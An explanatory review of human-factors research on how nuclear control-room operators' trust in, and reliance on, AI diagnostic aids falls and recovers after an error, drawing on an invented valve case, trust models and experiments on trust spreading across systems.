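# How control-room operators lose and regain trust in AI after an error

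## Trust, reliance and AI in the control room

Trust in automation is a topic in human factors research, the study of how people work with machines. It concerns when people act on an automated system's output and when they should. In a nuclear control room, this question is most pressing after the system has made a mistake, because the operator may then ignore good advice or keep taking bad advice. Either one delays the response to a fault in the plant.

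In an invented case, the water level in a tank is falling, and an AI diagnostic aid identifies valve A as stuck open. The operator sends a colleague, who finds that valve A is fine and valve B has failed. Engineers discover that somebody had swapped two sensor labels in the aid's settings, and they fix the problem within the week. A month later the level drops again, and the aid correctly identifies valve C. But the operator remembers valve A, ignores the screen and works through the drawings by hand, so she gets to valve C twenty minutes later than she could have.

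Whether she did anything wrong depends on how reliable the aid was after the repair and on what she knew about the repair.

### The operators' work and the jobs proposed for AI

Operators monitor the plant, work out the cause of anything abnormal, choose a response and carry it out, largely by following written procedures. Automatic controllers do much of the routine regulation, such as keeping the level in a tank steady, and separate safety systems shut the reactor down in an emergency. In *AI and Operational Boundaries*, Bye (2026) uses "control loop" to mean the functions that directly influence the plant's state in real time, and he includes the operators in it. Bye works at the Halden project, an international research programme based in Norway.

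Operators' work has changed as plants replace dials and switches with screens. *NuHF-Claw* (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes operators who navigate through displays to find readings and increasingly supervise automation. It links the new interfaces to new kinds of error, such as confusion over which mode a system is in. These operators would also have to supervise an AI aid.

The first candidate job for AI is filtering alarms. A single disturbance can set off a flood of them, and Bye notes that operators often read the flood as a pattern to get an overview of the plant. He suggests using AI filtering as advice that supplements the operators' own reading. A filter's worst errors are hard to notice because the operator never sees the alarms it removed.

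The task in the valve case is diagnosis. Enlit World's *New AI tool could change how nuclear plant workers solve problems* describes PRO-AID, a diagnostic tool developed by Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. PRO-AID finds faults using plant data and physics-based models. A second program puts the reasoning into a structured form and restricts what a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) can output. The language model then explains the fault in plain words. The developers intend the restriction to eliminate invented answers, but swapped sensor labels could still go undetected, and the operator would then read a fluent explanation of the wrong fault.

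AI could also help carry out procedures. Xiao and colleagues at Tsinghua University built a system in which a classifier first reads 33 plant measurements to identify what has gone wrong. Another program maps the written emergency procedure onto the operator's screens. Two more estimate how long a person would need for the steps, where that person might get confused, and how likely they are to make an error. If the risk passes a set threshold, a final check blocks automatic action and requires the operator's approval. The team tested the system on a simulator of a Chinese gas-cooled reactor. Because the later stages rely on the classifier's diagnosis, a wrong diagnosis could bring up the wrong procedure.

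The last job is answering questions about the state of the plant. In *Trustworthiness and Trust*, a literature review for Idaho National Laboratory, Yamani, Jackson and colleagues (2025) imagine operators asking a chat window for the plant's current status instead of collecting sensor readings by hand. The system in *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (2025), which runs on an experimental rig, adds live measurements, such as total power and average heater temperature, to the operator's question before the language model answers. One sample question is whether it is safe to increase reactor power. This is a request for advice on an action, and a wrong answer could matter much more than a badly chosen document.

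### What plants use now

American nuclear plants use generative AI mainly to search documents. IEEE Spectrum, quoted in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026), reports that nearly all of the 94 US reactors received an offer this year to bring AI into their operations, in a broad sense of the word, and that most accepted. The most prominent product is the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA), which its maker, Atomic Canyon (2026), opened to the whole North American fleet in August. One part of NIVA uses industry documents to answer plain-language questions, and another searches reports of past plant events. A third, for troubleshooting, is still in development, with a pilot planned for later in 2026.

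The same company installed an earlier product at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, under a deal announced in November 2024. World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* reports that this was said to be the first generative AI on site at a US nuclear plant. NIVA helps operators find their way through documents and does not diagnose live faults, though a newcomer could assume otherwise from Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026), which describes it as a help to "plant operators".

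Bye puts this kind of search outside the control loop, along with the machine learning that many utilities use to monitor the condition of equipment. The users are usually engineers, who have time to check an answer before anything happens in the plant. He warns that if someone connects the same search tool to a system that advises operators during a fault, it belongs inside the loop and regulators should treat it that way. NIVA's troubleshooting assistant could be inside or outside the loop, depending on who uses it and when.

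There is much less to report on AI inside the loop. Communications of the ACM's *Nuclear Power for AI, AI for Nuclear Power* quotes the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) as saying that it had received no requests to use AI in the activities it regulates. That statement dates from 2025 or earlier and covers only the United States. Nuclearn (2026), another vendor, announced in August that it plans to build AI-assisted decision support for operators using data from training simulators. OECD NEA's *AI in nuclear operations* describes a hypothetical use case in which an AI watches live sensor data for anomalies. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) brought regulators, plant operators and vendors together to work through it, and Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) reports that the participants later wrote a mock safety case for it.

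So the valve case is still hypothetical for the language-model aids that vendors now promote. Most evidence on what plants use comes from vendors and from the United States, and a utility elsewhere may have gone further without announcing it.

Exam results give some idea of how often such an aid would be wrong. *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination* (Hwang, Lee and Alam, 2026) reports an open model's scores on 14 past papers from the engineering-fundamentals part of the American operators' licensing exam, which has a pass mark of 80%. Without extra training, the model answered 52% of the questions correctly and passed no paper. After training on similar questions, and with handbooks to consult, it passed 8 of the 14. The researchers chose a model small enough to run on one workstation because utilities often may not send plant information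 to outside servers. The scores therefore show what one plant-hosted model could do in mid-2026, and stronger closed models may well do better. The exam papers also leave out emergency procedures and anything specific to a site.

Bye writes that AI engineers may be pleased with 94% correct answers, while nuclear process control calls for failure rates of around one in a million. At 94% accuracy, if errors are independent, an operator who asks twenty questions has about a 71% chance of getting at least one wrong answer. Operators who are given a language model are therefore likely to see it fail early.

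### Trust, reliance and the ways they go wrong

Yamani and colleagues, following a 2004 review by John Lee and Katrina See, define trust as the attitude that a system will help a person reach a goal when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is whether the person accepts, checks or ignores the system's output. The operator in the valve case might have little trust in the aid but follow it because the shift is short of people, or trust it and still check every answer because the plant's rules require her to.

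Engineers often use "trust" to mean how well the system performs. Bye would call that trustworthiness and keep "trust" for the user's side. He points out that a user can trust a system that gives wrong answers and distrust one that is always right.

Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the system is for the task at hand. If an aid is excellent on pumps but poor on valves, a single level of trust would be wrong for both. Disuse means ignoring or switching off a system that would have improved performance. Over-reliance means accepting an output that the operator should have checked or rejected. In the valve case, the operator's refusal to look at the aid's second answer is disuse if the repair had worked.

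A false alarm is a warning with no event behind it, and a miss is an event with no warning. The aid's first diagnosis contained both errors. It reported a failure in valve A that had not happened and missed the real one in valve B. A single accuracy figure can hide the difference between these errors. If one reading in a thousand comes from a real fault, a detector that never warns is right 99.9% of the time but misses every fault.

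The recalibration delay is the time, or the number of uses, from when a system works properly again until trust or reliance matches the system's reliability. In the invented case, the delay began when the engineers repaired the system and had not ended a month later.

### Why trust and reliance need separate measures

The quickest way to measure trust is with a single-item rating, such as "How much do you trust this aid, from 0 to 100?" It takes a few seconds, so an experimenter can repeat it after every alarm and plot how trust falls and recovers. But one number may mix a judgement about accuracy, a general unease about AI and a wish to please the experimenter.

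Longer questionnaires measure trust with several statements. The best known is the Jian checklist, which Jiun-Yin Jian, Ann Bisantz and Colin Drury published in 2000. It has twelve statements, some about suspicion and harm and others about confidence and reliability, and people rate each on a seven-point scale from "not at all" to "extremely". Twelve items are too many to answer in the middle of a simulated emergency, so the checklist suits the start and end of a session better than the minutes after an error. Neither instrument alone can show whether trust is calibrated, because a score of 5 out of 7 does not correspond to a fixed percentage of correct diagnoses. To compare trust with reliability, a researcher has to ask people how often they think the aid is right, or watch what they do.

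Researchers usually measure operators' behaviour by the acceptance rate, the share of the aid's outputs that the operator accepts. This rate can be misleading. Suppose an aid is right in 90 cases out of 100. One operator accepts the 90 correct answers and rejects the 10 wrong ones, while another accepts 80 of the correct answers and all 10 wrong ones. Both have an acceptance rate of 90%, equal to the aid's reliability, but only the first is using the aid well. Researchers therefore need to count acceptance separately for correct and incorrect outputs. It also helps to record the operator's own diagnosis before the aid gives its answer, because an operator who had already reached the same diagnosis is not relying on the aid by agreeing with it.

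Checking behaviour provides some of the information that acceptance rates miss. An experimenter can log whether the operator opens the trend display for the valve, how long she spends there, where she looks and whether she sends someone to inspect the valve. An operator who accepts every answer after a two-minute check relies on the aid very differently from one who accepts every answer at a glance, even though their acceptance rates are the same. But where procedures require checks, checking reflects obedience to the procedure as much as doubt about the aid.

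Limited evidence suggests that people's stated trust in AI and their reliance on it change by different amounts after an error. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) reviews six studies of people using AI advice. Only one, by Klingbeil and colleagues (2024), deliberately exposed participants to AI errors. Participants' trust ratings fell more than their reliance did, and they kept following bad advice, so the ratings alone would have overstated how much their behaviour changed. In a second study, by Fahnenstich and colleagues, higher risk shifted stated trust more than it shifted reliance. None of the six studies took place in a control room, and Fike and colleagues found no formal analysis of calibration in any of them.

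### When trust ought to fall

Fike and colleagues argue that designers should aim for calibrated trust instead of treating higher trust as better. On that view, a fall in trust after an error is often correct, because the error is evidence about the aid's reliability. How far trust should fall depends on the aid's record. If an operator judges an aid simply by its share of correct answers, one error after 19 correct diagnoses lowers its score from 100% to 95%, while one error after three correct diagnoses lowers it to 75%. The same error therefore justifies a much larger loss of trust in an AI aid during its first months in a control room, when operators have little experience with it.

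The cause of an error also affects which outputs an operator has reason to doubt. Until the engineers fixed the swapped labels, the operator had good reason to reject any diagnosis that used those two sensors, but much less reason to reject one about a pump on the other side of the plant. People often do not make this distinction, and one error can lower their trust in unrelated outputs.

Some of an operator's delay in trusting an AI aid again after a repair is reasonable, because she cannot see that it works and has to infer it. If she goes only by what happens on her own shifts and wants to be 95% confident that the aid's error rate is now below 5%, she would need to see 59 correct diagnoses in a row. That could take years at a plant where real faults are rare. A record of the engineers' tests after the repair, or a run of simulated faults in training, could give her the same evidence in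 days. How much of her caution counts as disuse depends partly on whether anyone showed her that evidence.

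## Why one error can lower trust in everything the system says

After the aid wrongly identified valve A, the operator in the invented case ignored its next diagnosis, which concerned a different valve. Researchers have suggested that trust may fall this broadly because people expect machines to be perfect, notice errors more than successes, lose their understanding of how the system works, or treat all AI systems as one kind of thing. More than one of these reasons can apply to the same operator, but they lead to different predictions about which outputs she will doubt and what would restore her trust.

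### Expecting perfection and noticing errors

The perfect automation schema is the belief that automation should work perfectly and is useless if it does not. Mary Dzindolet and her colleagues proposed the idea to explain why people ignore good automated advice. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) describes experiments in which students looked at about 200 photographs of terrain for three-quarters of a second each and decided whether a camouflaged soldier was present. An automated detector gave its answer only after the students had given theirs. At the end, the students could earn cafeteria coupons for correct answers in ten randomly chosen trials, and had to choose whether to be scored on their own answers or the detector's. Even among those who learned that the detector had done far better than they did, 81% chose their own answers.

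In later experiments with nearly 275 students, the group found that people said they preferred automated aids to human ones but were more likely to underuse them. The group used the schema to explain this mismatch: people expect a human adviser to make occasional mistakes, while a machine's error contradicts what they believed about the machine. This suggests that an operator will lose more trust after an AI aid's error than after a colleague's identical error. It also suggests that she will distrust all of the aid's output, because she has changed her mind about the machine as a whole.

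Merritt and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Individual Differences in the Perfect Automation Schema*, developed a questionnaire that splits the schema into two parts. People with high expectations believe that automation will perform almost without error. People who think in all-or-none terms believe that a system is not worth using if it makes any errors. Gibson, a personnel psychologist, points to a discussion in which Merritt's team treats all-or-none thinking as the better measure of the schema and high expectations as closer to a general inclination to trust machines. An operator with high expectations could still put up with an occasional error.

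Rieger, Kugler and colleagues write in *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema* that more recent research has contradicted the earlier findings that supported the schema. The schema may also fit older automation better than it fits language models, since an operator who has used a chatbot at home probably does not expect perfection from an aid built on the same technology.

Whatever operators believe about machines, they may also lose trust because errors are easier to notice than successes. When the aid wrongly identified valve A, a colleague walked to the valve and came back with the news, but nothing happens when an aid correctly reports that nothing is wrong. Suppose an aid gives 100 answers and 95 are right. An operator who notices all five errors but only one in five of the successes will remember 19 successes and five errors. Weighing what she saw fairly, she will judge the aid to be right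 79% of the time. If this is the problem, showing her the successes she missed should restore her trust. The same reasoning predicts that operators will trust an aid too much when its errors are harder to notice than its successes, as when an AI filter removes an important alarm from the screen.

### Losing the mental model and judging by category

An error may also contradict the operator's mental model, which is her understanding of what the system contains and how it works. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018) describe an accurate mental model as the first stage of trust, because it lets the operator predict what the system will do. If she assumed that the aid received correct sensor data, her model cannot explain an error caused by swapped labels. Until she finds an explanation, she cannot tell which other outputs are safe, so she doubts all of them.

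On this account, an error that the operator can explain should lower her trust much less. Earlier results reviewed in *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) fit this prediction. A small fault with unpredictable effects lowered trust more than a large fault that produced a constant error, and people relied on faulty automation if they knew about the fault in advance.

In *How Can I Trust You?*, Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025) tested predictions from the mental-model account on 40 people in a driving simulator. The automated car twice swerved into the next lane for about 20 seconds, either early or late in a drive of about 15 minutes. The researchers expected trust to drop immediately and recover more slowly as drivers revised their mental models. Trust did drop immediately, and it recovered fully over time.

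Two other predictions failed. Drivers stopped their extra monitoring as soon as the swerving ended, when they should still have been revising their mental models of the car. Late failures also reduced trust as much as early ones, although drivers should have understood the car better by then. With 40 drivers split between the two timings, the experiment could have missed a modest difference. Still, the account predicted drivers' trust ratings better than their behaviour.

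People can also judge a system by the category they put it in. Lee and See argue that much trust works this way, because judging by category, role or reputation takes less effort than working through the evidence. An operator who thinks of the diagnostic aid, the document search tool and the chatbot on her phone as "AI" may trust all three less when one fails. She could then come to distrust other vendors' products too, and colleagues who only heard about the error could come to share her distrust. If so, teaching operators how the systems differ should help. People do not always generalise so widely, and in some early experiments with simulated plants, distrust did not spread beyond the controller that had failed.

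### How disuse removes the evidence

Lee and See describe trust and reliance as a loop. The operator forms beliefs about the aid from what she sees of it, and her trust grows out of those beliefs. Her trust, her workload, the risk she perceives and her confidence in her own skill together influence whether she intends to use the aid. She acts on that intention if she has the time and the equipment allows it. Her choice affects what she sees of the aid next, which in turn shapes her beliefs.

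After an error, the loop can hold trust down. An operator who ignores the aid does not see its correct answers, so her last memory of it is still valve A, even if it has improved since. Without new evidence, she has no reason to trust it more, and she keeps ignoring it. The loop can also push trust too high. Lee and See note that people monitor highly trusted automation less, so they may miss occasional faults and trust it even more.

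How much evidence an operator misses by not using an aid depends on what the aid does. While she runs a pump by hand, she can't see how well the automatic controller would have run it. A diagnostic aid's answers stay on the screen, so after working through the drawings herself, she can look at them and find that the aid had also identified valve C. This makes it easier for her to start using the aid again, provided she looks and finds out what was actually wrong with the plant. On a busy shift, the maintenance team may learn the answer without telling her.

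Small initial differences in trust can grow. Suppose two operators see the same error, but one is slightly more forgiving. She uses the aid again and sees it succeed, while the other works by hand and gets no new evidence about it. A month later, they have very different opinions of the aid.

Self-confidence can affect how much trust people lose after an error. In a study of a car navigation aid that Lee and See describe, errors lowered trust and reliance more among drivers in a familiar city, who were surer of their own knowledge. Experienced operators might react the same way, because their own knowledge is a good alternative to the aid.

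The loop explains why trust might stay low, but as Ebinger and colleagues point out, it doesn't specify when recovery begins or how long it lasts. John Lee and Neville Moray fitted a time-series model to the delay in their experiments. A simpler model shows how the delay depends on how much weight people give to failures.

### Counting successes and failures with different weights

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, represent a person's trust as a beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each level of trust between 0 and 1 is. Two running totals, α and β, determine its shape. Each success adds an amount wₛ to α, and each failure adds an amount w_f to β. The predicted level of trust is the average of the distribution:

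trust = α / (α + β)

The starting values of α and β represent the person's opinion of the system before she uses it. If she starts with no opinion and gives every success and failure a weight of one, her trust is the share of correct answers. As the totals grow, each new success or failure changes her trust less.

Here is an invented example. An operator with no prior opinion has seen an aid succeed 19 times and fail once, and she has counted each event as one. Her trust is 19/20, or 0.95. The aid then fails during a serious plant fault, and she counts this failure as five. Her trust falls to 19/25, or 0.76. If she had counted it as one, her trust would have fallen only to about 0.90. She now needs to observe 35 successes to get back to 0.90, because (19 + 35)/(25 + 35) is 0.90. At one observed success a shift, that takes 35 shifts. Getting all the way back to 0.95 would take 95. (The example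 departs from the original model, which gives each person a single weight for all failures.)

Only the successes the operator sees raise her trust. If she looks at the aid on one shift in five, recovery takes 175 shifts instead of 35. If she never looks, her trust stays at 0.76.

Further errors would also interrupt the recovery. If errors are independent, an aid that is right 95% of the time has only about a 17% chance of giving 35 correct answers in a row. Guo and Yang show that over a very long period trust settles at

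r × wₛ / (r × wₛ + (1 − r) × w_f)

where r is the system's reliability. If the operator goes on counting every failure as five successes, her trust in an aid with 95% reliability will settle at 0.79. To hold her trust at 0.90, the aid would have to be right about 98% of the time. The operator who noticed only one success in five also arrived at 79%. The model therefore cannot distinguish a person who takes failures more seriously from one who misses most of the successes.

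Guo and Yang tested the model on data from 39 people who controlled four simulated drones while a detector warned them of threats. The detector was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, and participants rated their trust after each of 100 trials. The model used each person's first ten ratings and every tenth rating after that. Its typical error in predicting the rest was 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.10 and 0.14 for two earlier models. Failures generally affected trust more than successes did.

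Results were more mixed in a larger experiment, reported in *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (Chung and Yang, 2024). In it, 130 people with an average age of 23 did a similar task with a detector that was right only 62% to 70% of the time. Chung and Yang sorted the participants into three groups by how high their trust was and how closely it followed the model.

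| Group | People | Weight of a success | Weight of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian decision makers (trust followed the model) | 91 | 2.21 | 1.88 |
| Disbelievers (trust stayed low) | 25 | 0.43 | 6.48 |
| Oscillators (trust swung widely) | 14 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| Everyone | 130 | 1.64 | 2.57 |

Across all participants, a failure affected trust about 1.6 times as much as a success, far less than the five times in the invented example. In the largest group, successes counted slightly more than failures. Among the disbelievers, one failure cancelled out about 15 successes.

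These results somewhat support the idea that people distrust automation because they overlook its successes. Chung and Yang told participants after every trial whether the detector had been right, so successes were as visible as failures. Under those conditions, most participants gave failures no extra weight.

The results fit the perfect automation schema less well. On the schema questionnaire, which participants filled in beforehand, the disbelievers had the lowest expectations of automation, at 1.55 out of 5 compared with 1.88 in the largest group. The groups did not differ significantly in all-or-none thinking. If high expectations made failures more damaging to trust, the disbelievers should have been the most forgiving. But this is a weak test, because few participants expected near-perfect automation and the disbelievers had little trust to lose.

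The fitted values also imply only a small drop in trust after one error. With the average values for the largest group, a single failure at the start lowers predicted trust from 0.644 to 0.640. These participants had already seen examples of false alarms and misses in a practice session, and their detector was wrong about a third of the time. An operator who has seen 20 diagnoses from an aid that is nearly always right has much more reason to react to an error.

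Guo and Yang list several limits of their model that matter in a control room. It assumes that the system's reliability stays constant, but repairs can change it. It also assumes that each answer is either right or wrong and that the person finds out immediately. But a diagnosis may identify the right pipe and the wrong valve, and confirming it may take days. The model also gives each person one level of trust in the whole system, so it can describe how far trust falls, but not whether an error about a valve should affect trust in a diagnosis of a pump.

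### When a broad loss of trust is reasonable

After the system misdiagnoses a valve, the operator has reason to doubt its pump diagnosis if both rely on the same model, sensor or training data, because whatever caused the first error may also affect the second diagnosis. If the two diagnoses share nothing that could have caused the error, the mistake about the valve is no reason to doubt the pump diagnosis.

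Another invented example shows how far one error can reasonably lower trust. An operator thinks there is a 5% chance that the engineers set the aid up badly. A badly set-up aid would get half of its diagnoses wrong, and a properly set-up one would get 2% wrong, so before using it she should expect 4.4% of its diagnoses to be wrong. If its first diagnosis is wrong, the probability of a bad set-up rises from 5% to 57%, because errors are much more common with a bad set-up. She should now expect 29% of further diagnoses to be wrong. Her trust has fallen from about 0.96 to 0.71, although she has no bias against machines and gives failures no extra weight.

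Suppose the engineers then find and correct the bad set-up. If the operator is certain that they have succeeded, the error rate she expects should drop to 2%, which is lower than before the error, even without new successes. In the beta model, she would have to regain her trust one success at a time. A reasonable operator who knows the cause and believes in the repair could therefore recover her trust much faster than that model predicts.

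The outputs of a real aid rely on some of the same components, but not all. In PRO-AID, Argonne's diagnostic tool, a mistake in the physics-based model of a pump would be a reason to doubt diagnoses of similar pumps. If the language model misdescribes a correct diagnosis, the operator has reason to be wary of its other explanations, for any equipment, but not of the underlying diagnoses.

When an aid uses a single language model to answer every question, all its answers come from the same training data, so each error is some evidence about the rest. The strength of that evidence depends on whether the errors cluster in particular topics. Two vendors may also build their products on the same language model, so treating all AI systems as alike, though crude, would be partly right for those two products.

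When an error occurs, the operator seldom knows the cause. Pak and Rovira (2023), in *A theoretical model to explain mixed effects of trust repair strategies*, argue that people work out a cause for themselves only when they have the motivation, ability and opportunity. In their example, a self-driving car moves abruptly and apologises without explaining why. A driver who can see that the car was avoiding a pothole will work out the reason herself, though they think such cases may be rare. An operator dealing with a plant fault has little attention to spare for finding the cause, so doubting every output until somebody finds it may be her best policy.

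An operator's behaviour can also change more sharply than her beliefs. Suppose that accepting a wrong diagnosis is nine times as bad as rejecting a correct one. She should then accept a diagnosis without checking it only if she thinks it is at least 90% likely to be right. If one error lowers her estimate of the system's accuracy from 95% to 76%, and she has no reason to treat one diagnosis differently from another, she will accept every diagnosis unchecked before the error and none afterwards. A researcher who recorded only her acceptances would see her abandon the system, although her estimate of its accuracy had fallen by only a fifth.

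## Experiments on whether distrust spreads beyond the output that failed

After an AI aid misdiagnoses a valve, an operator might distrust its other outputs, such as its pump diagnoses. She might also distrust a separate system, such as another vendor's alarm filter, or AI in general. Researchers have tested all three kinds of spread, mostly on students and paid online survey respondents. Some experiments recorded what people did with a system's output, while others described a failure and asked people for their opinions. No single experiment shows that trained operators reject everything a system tells them after one error.

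### Several aids on one screen

Keller and Rice (2009), in *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, asked 36 people to watch two gauges while doing a tracking task that simulated flying a drone. Each gauge had its own automated aid, which participants could agree with or ignore. *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?* (Rice, Winter and colleagues, 2016) reports that the aids were right 100%, 85% or 75% of the time. Participants combined their experience of both aids into one impression of how reliable the whole system was, so their trust in a perfect aid depended on the aid next to it.

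Judging aids together can cause over-reliance as well as disuse. Suppose one aid is always right and the other is right 75% of the time. A person who gives them equal weight will treat both as 87.5% reliable, so she will check the good aid more than she needs to and the bad one less than she should.

*Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* (2019) reports a similar failure to tell aids apart. Its 96 participants monitored three automated displays that were right 70%, 85% and 95% of the time. The worst display made six times as many errors as the best, but eye tracking showed that participants divided their attention about equally among the three.

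With only two gauges, a faulty aid makes up half of the system. Rice and colleagues describe a follow-up with four gauges, in which three perfect aids accompanied each imperfect one. The faulty aid still lowered trust in the others. Participants had no tracking task, so being busy flying could not explain why they judged the aids as a group.

In *Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task*, Geels-Blair, Rice and Schwark increased the number of gauges to eight, with one aid that was right 70% of the time. Rice and colleagues report that participants grouped the aids together, even though the faulty one would lower the system's average accuracy only to about 96% if the other seven were perfect. They also report that false alarms spread more distrust than misses did.

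People can tell aids apart when the task makes it easy. Sandry, Schwark and colleagues (2011), in *Operator Aid-Switching in a Case of Redundant Automation*, gave participants two aids for the same target search. The better aid deteriorated until it was worse than the other, and participants switched to whichever was more reliable. They could compare the aids directly because both did the same job, whereas each aid in the gauge experiments monitored a different gauge.

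### Simulated plants and a simulated house

Experiments with simulated plants found much less spread. *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* (Lopez, Watkins and Pak, 2022) describes an early-1990s experiment in which John Lee and Neville Moray had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant with three subsystems. Participants could run each subsystem by hand or leave it on automatic. One subsystem occasionally failed to act, but participants' trust in the other two was unaffected.

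In *Experimental studies of trust and human intervention in a process*, Muir and Moray found that people who distrusted one function of an automatic component also lost trust in another function of the same component, but not in an independent component. Any sign of incompetence lowered their trust, even one that did not affect the plant's performance.

These experiments are the closest in this section to control-room work. Their implications for an AI aid depend on what the operator sees as one component. A pump controller and a valve controller are separate machines, but a language model that diagnoses pumps and valves looks more like one component with two functions. If operators see it that way, a wrong answer about a valve should lower their trust in its answers about pumps, but not in an unconnected alarm filter.

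Lopez and colleagues tested whether how a system is presented changes what people see as one component. They asked 82 students to set the lights in four rooms of a simulated house, either by hand or through a voice assistant. The automation worked perfectly in every room at first, but then worked only 60% of the time in one room. Some students had a single assistant for the whole house, and the others had four, each with its own name and voice.

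With one assistant, the students' trust ratings changed for all four rooms, but with four assistants, trust fell only for the room where the automation had become unreliable. Both groups used the automation less only in that room.

This may not apply to a control room, because the students lost nothing if a light was wrong and found out after every trial whether the automation had worked. An operator seldom finds out that quickly.

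Making components look different may not be enough to stop distrust of one from spreading to the others. Lopez and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people worked with four drones of different colours, sizes and wing shapes, and distrust still spread. A chat window that answers for several diagnostic tools is closer to the house with one voice. Lopez and colleagues also note that designers may sometimes want distrust to spread, because some plants are safe only when every subsystem works.

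### Imagined failures on an aircraft

Rice and colleagues asked 94 Americans to imagine a four-hour flight. In some participants' version, the oxygen masks dropped by mistake and the pilot explained that the automation had failed. All participants then rated their trust in the masks, the autopilot, the flaps, the landing gear and the seat video screen. A second experiment, with 120 people, used a scenario about a rental car with a faulty low-fuel light.

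Trust was lower in the groups that read about a failure. The effect size, partial eta squared, was 0.37 for the aircraft and 0.33 for the car. Partial eta squared is the share of the variation in ratings that a factor explains, after removing the variation explained by the other factors. These effects are large, but they combine the failed device with the four that had not failed, so they do not measure spread alone. An earlier mask study, *Using System-wide Trust Theory to Analyze Passenger Loss of Trust*, compared the devices and found that trust in the other devices usually fell nearly as much as trust in the masks.

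Mehta and Rice, in *System Wide Trust*, gave a similar scenario to 392 people in the United States and India and also asked about the airline's staff. Participants in both countries lost trust in four unrelated devices and in the pilot, co-pilot, flight attendants, maintenance manager and chief executive.

Some of this loss could be reasonable. A passenger who knows nothing else about the aircraft can take the failure of the masks as evidence of poor maintenance, which would affect other equipment too. The failure seems less relevant to the flight attendants. Mehta and Rice found that participants' emotions accounted for at least part of the link between the failure and their ratings, so participants may not have been reasoning about maintenance at all.

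An operator knows far more about her plant than these passengers knew about their aircraft, and she has watched its other systems work, often for years. Rice and colleagues ask whether trained pilots would give the same answers, and whether the pilots' actions would match their answers.

### Algorithm aversion

Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey introduced the term "algorithm aversion" in 2015 for a reluctance to use an algorithm even when it performs better than a person. In five studies, participants saw forecasts by a statistical algorithm, a person, both or neither. They then chose whether their pay would depend on the algorithm's future forecasts or the person's. Those who had seen the algorithm's forecasts, including its mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it beat the person.

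Money depended on the participants' choice, but they had to accept or reject the algorithm as a whole and could not keep only the forecasts they thought it was good at. The experiments show that errors can make people give up an algorithm that would serve them better, but not whether people who could accept some forecasts and reject others would reject them all.

*Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reviews several later results that limit the effect. Prahl and Van Swol (2017) also found that bad advice reduced reliance on an algorithm more than on a person, but Berger and colleagues (2021) found no such difference when the algorithm could learn. Before any error, people often don't prefer a human adviser, and Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that they preferred algorithms for numerical estimates.

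So people do not avoid algorithms in general, and they do not always lose more trust in an algorithm than in a person after an error. Klingbeil's experiment, described earlier, also fits badly with a strong form of the theory, because participants who saw an AI make errors kept following its bad advice. An operator may believe that a current AI aid learns from its mistakes, as the algorithm in Berger's experiment could. But many such aids do not change between updates, so she might forgive an error that the aid will repeat.

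### From one algorithm to another

Algorithm aversion concerns the algorithm that made the error. Longoni and colleagues asked whether people also expect a different algorithm to fail. They ran 13 studies with 3,724 participants. In a typical study, participants read that an algorithm in one American state had miscalculated people's benefits. They rated how likely an algorithm in another state was to make wrong calculations, from 1 (unlikely) to 7 (likely). Other participants read the same story about a person and rated how likely another person was to make wrong calculations.

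The table gives average ratings from six of the studies. The effect size d is the gap between the two averages divided by the typical spread of individual ratings.

| Participants | Subject of the error | Another algorithm | Another person | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 205 online workers | Disability benefits | 5.32 | 4.84 | 0.36 |
| 300 people, representative of the US | Social security payments | 4.81 | 4.30 | 0.35 |
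| 202 people with a technology background | Unemployment benefit fraud | 5.30 | 4.78 | 0.34 |
| 502 online workers | Unemployment benefits | 5.44 | 4.77 | 0.55 |
| 201 parents and expectant parents | Family benefits | 5.24 | 4.24 | 0.63 |
| 200 online workers | Consumer complaints | 5.32 | 4.40 | 0.65 |

These are small to medium effects. If you picked one reader of each story at random, the reader of the algorithm story would give the higher rating about 60% of the time with a d of 0.35, and about 68% of the time with a d of 0.65. With no effect, it would be 50%.

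None of these six studies included a group that read about no failure. Participants might already have thought algorithms were worse at this work, in which case the failure they read about would not have caused the gap. Longoni and colleagues partly addressed this by telling everyone in the unemployment benefits study that 35% to 40% of such calculations were wrong, and the gap remained.

In another study, with 403 people, some participants were told that different contractors had trained the states' algorithms, so the algorithms had very little in common. Among them, the gap nearly disappeared, with average ratings of 4.64 for another algorithm and 4.45 for another person. This is better evidence that participants were generalising from one algorithm to the next, since a general dislike of algorithms should have persisted despite the description. But the description was almost an instruction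 not to generalise, and a vendor's assurance that its product is different might persuade an operator less.

The gap was about as large among people with a technology background as in the representative sample, and it did not vary with scores on a 16-question quiz about AI and algorithms. Operators who know how AI works in general may therefore still distrust a new aid because another one failed. Knowing how the two aids differ may help more.

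Human oversight did make a difference. After participants read about an algorithm's failure, their average rating was 5.39 when another algorithm made the final decision and 4.30 when it only assisted a person who made the decision (d = 0.81). Control-room aids that only give advice are closer to the second arrangement. But participants were rating the joint decision of the algorithm and the person, while an operator has to decide whether to believe the algorithm's advice. She might trust the combination because she expects to catch the algorithm's errors.

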